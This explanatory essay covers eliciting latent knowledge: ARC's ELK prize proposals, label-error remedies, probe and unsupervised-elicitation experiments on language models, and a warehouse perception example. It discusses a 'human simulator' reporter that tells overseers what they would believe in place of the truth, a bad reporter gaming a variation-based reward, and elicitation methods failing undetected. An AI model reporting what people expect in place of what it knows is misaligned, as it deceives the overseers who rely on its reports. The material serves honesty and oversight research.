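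Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a competition that drew 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, and sets out the main approaches with counterexamples. Some entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, since a human simulator gives the same answer whether or not a perfect theft has occurred. But a bad reporter could earn this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the video.

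The counterexamples show that these methods can fail, but not how often they would. In a real warehouse, training could produce either a module that reports what is on the floor or one that reports what a person would believe. If the second sensor gives a strong return from anything on the floor, checking for a strong return is a much simpler rule than recognising crates and sheeting in a picture, and the module may learn that rule. If the developers start from a network already trained on photographs, it already has useful camera features and may never learn to use the second sensor.

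### Bad data or bad learning?

Yudkowsky's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* emphasizes erroneous data more. In his example, one person places objects on a pedestal and another presses a button when she sees a strawberry. The label depends on the object, on how it looks to her, and on whether her finger hits the button. Concepts nearer the end of this chain predict the label better because they also account for mistakes. If she slips on a banana peel and presses the button while a scarf is on the pedestal, a model that accounts for banana peels will fit the data better than one that considers only strawberries. In the limit of a very capable learner, the best classifier always includes a model of the labeler.

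One remedy Yudkowsky suggests resembles a label model. The learner would keep everything it infers about the labeler in a separate part of its model, and learn a simple connection between strawberries and labels. He thought machine learning might make some early progress on this, but worried that a more capable system would get around the separation. Its concept of a strawberry could come to include complicated properties of the object that predict whether a person will be fooled.

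Christiano and colleagues consider data errors more manageable. They argue that developers have several promising ways to remove or tolerate them, whereas training can produce the human simulator even when the data is perfect. A learning bias that favoured the direct translator would also still work despite some mistakes in the data, so they want to know how strong a bias is achievable before deciding how clean the data must be. They see their disagreement with Yudkowsky as being about which part of the problem to work on first.

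For perception, label errors are the more pressing problem in practice, because the reward for copying them grows with every mislabeled frame, while the initial preference does not grow with the data. The warehouse labels are wrong on 4% of frames even without slips, and ImageNet's error rate is higher, though not all of its errors are predictable. But Christiano and colleagues are right that cleaning the labels would not settle which of the two reporters the model learns.

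### Remedies for imperfect labels

Their appendix on data errors proposes a more forgiving loss. The developers would compare the reporter's answer with an alternative and penalise it only if it is unambiguously worse, rather than rewarding an exact match with a person's answer. This removes the advantage a human simulator gets from predicting people's wording or arbitrary choices. A correct report of the sheeting would still be penalised, because the labelers are confident that the floor is empty.

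A critic could make labelers less confident. It is an AI system trained to point out how a person's judgment might be wrong, so that the person can decline to answer. Suppose the critic relies on the cheap sensor from the earlier example and raises a caveat on the 116 empty-looking frames where that sensor reports an obstacle. If labelers decline to judge those frames, only 4 of the remaining 724 have a hidden obstacle, so the error rate falls from 4.8% to about 0.6%. The team loses a tenth of its good examples of empty floor but has enough left. This depends on the critic being able to detect what the labelers miss, and on the labelers taking its caveats seriously.

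The appendix also suggests learning from fewer examples. If 10,000 labels are enough to train an honest reporter and the error rate is well below one in 10,000, the training set may contain no errors. However, some ways of learning faster, such as letting the reporter reuse the predictor's knowledge of people, could favour the human simulator.

Developers could also find the labels that most influence the reporter and either discard them or check them more carefully. To find them, they would take cases where the two reporters disagree and calculate which training labels push the answer toward the human simulator's. This suits a dataset with a few harmful mistakes, but it would work badly on a million warehouse frames with 40,000 similar mistakes, because removing any one of them changes almost nothing. Checking a suspicious frame helps only if the checker has better information than the original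 picture provides.

For practical use, Christiano and colleagues recommend training a varied set of reporters and treating an action as problematic if any of them reports tampering. They reason that a reporter that does well in training but fails later has most likely failed by giving the answers a person would give. An alarm that no person would raise therefore deserves attention, even if only one reporter raises it.

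Dawid–Skene does the opposite. It discounted the only warehouse labeler who could read the second sensor. The alarm rule would have caught 38 of the 40 hidden obstacles.

The rule makes false alarms more frequent. If ten reporters each raise a false alarm on 0.5% of empty floors, independently of one another, the robot stops unnecessarily on about 5% of empty floors. The rule also works only if at least one reporter is a direct translator. If each reporter independently had a one-in-five chance of being one, ten reporters would include at least one 89% of the time, but reporters trained in similar ways may all share the same learning bias. Christiano and colleagues add that the argument fails if the developers train reporters to be alarming, or to differ just for variety.

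### Experiments with language models

Early experiments tested whether a network's internal activity can reveal the right answer when its output is wrong. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained language models to answer correctly when a prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. For example, when checking addition, a model learned to accept Bob's sum only if its first digit was one too high. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations.

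Training a probe on Alice's prompts is ambiguous in the same way as training a reporter. The probe could learn to detect either the correct answer or what the model is about to output, because the two coincide for Alice. When the name changed to Bob, probes on the middle layers usually still gave correct answers, while probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's wrong output. The learning bias here often favoured the correct answer, but this depended on which layer was probed.

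The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUC between untruthful and truthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those used for training. These probes relied on trusted labels for Alice's prompts, so the researchers also tested two methods that use no labels and instead look for a consistent difference between a statement and its negation. One is contrast-consistent search (CCS), and the other uses the direction in which the differences vary most.

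| Method | Trained on Alice's easy questions | Trained on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Best probe with labels | 75% | – |
| CCS | 54% | 15% |
| Direction of greatest variation | 54% | 36% |

The figures are the share of the gap recovered on Bob's hard questions. The unsupervised methods did much worse when given the full range of questions, even though not needing trusted labels was supposed to be their advantage. They also needed some correct labels to determine which end of the scale meant "true", just as a label model can't determine which latent class is which.

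A later method did much better without labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for a set of labels that a language model finds coherent. The score for a set is

*U* = *α* Σᵢ log P(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, all the other labeled examples) − number of contradictions.

The first term is high when the model can predict each label *y*ᵢ from its example *x*ᵢ and the rest of the set, and *α* sets this term's weight. The second term penalises contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct. The search starts with a few random labels, adds or revises one at a time, and mostly keeps changes that raise the score. On a test of common misconceptions, a model trained on the resulting labels was right 90.9% of the time, compared with 92.0% for one trained on the correct labels and 63.0% for CCS.

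In the most relevant test, the task was to pick which of two blog posts a man had written. People were right 60% of the time, while the method reached 80%, about the same as training on correct labels. The bloggers had stated their own gender, so the answer key didn't depend on the labelers' guesses. The human figure comes from five people and only 100 test examples, but its margin of error of about 10 points is too small to explain the 20-point gap. A language model can therefore contain an answer that people mostly can't give, and developers can sometimes extract it without being given any correct answers.

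The method finds a concept that already stands out to the model. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than chance, because nothing in the task pointed to that preference. For a perception module, the greater worry is that a concept other than the truth stands out to the model.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested this possibility with unsupervised methods and with methods trained on easier questions. One method was related to the search by Wen and colleagues but took less compute. In one test, each prompt for a maths problem mentioned a person who agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random. This stated belief lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, and was the most harmful of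 the three distractions tested. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

Canavan and colleagues also used political statements labeled for both accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was accurate, nearly all the methods still produced labels that matched its political leaning better than its accuracy. The exceptions were methods that combined many probes, but even these did not solve the problem reliably across the tests. These methods combined the probes by weighting their scores, so the result doesn't test the advice to heed a single alarm.

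Most methods were also poor at ranking safe computer commands above malicious ones when 99% or all of the training examples were safe, with an AUC of at most 0.75. With the larger of two language models, a probe trained on an unrelated easy task reached 0.87. Hidden obstacles are rare too, as malicious commands were here, and in both settings a team without correct labels may not notice that its method has failed. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go undetected until they cause serious harm.

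### From text to sensors

These experiments support the idea that a network can represent something its output or its human labelers get wrong, but they give weaker support to the idea that a warehouse perception module would represent hidden sheeting. A language model learns from vast amounts of text where distinguishing true from false helps predict the next word. Training a detector only on labels provides no such incentive to distinguish the sheeting from bare floor, and a reporter can't extract the information if it isn't in the network.

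A network trained to predict its sensors would have to distinguish sheeting from concrete, whatever the labelers said, to forecast the second sensor's next reading or the jolt when a wheel hits something. Such a network corresponds to the predictor in the vault. Many of the language experiments also depend on adding "yes" or "no" to a question and comparing the results. This method has no direct equivalent for a radar return, although a model that processes both images and text could answer such questions.

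Perception is easier to check than many of the questions people hope to ask advanced AI systems, because someone can place sheeting on the floor and know it is there. The team could train a probe on visible obstacles and well-lit empty floor, then test it on frames with planted sheeting, which were not in its training data. If the probe detects the sheeting while the module outputs "path clear", the network has the information and the reporter is at fault. If the probe fails, the team should test one trained directly on planted sheeting before concluding that the information is missing, because the first probe may have learned to detect only what people see.
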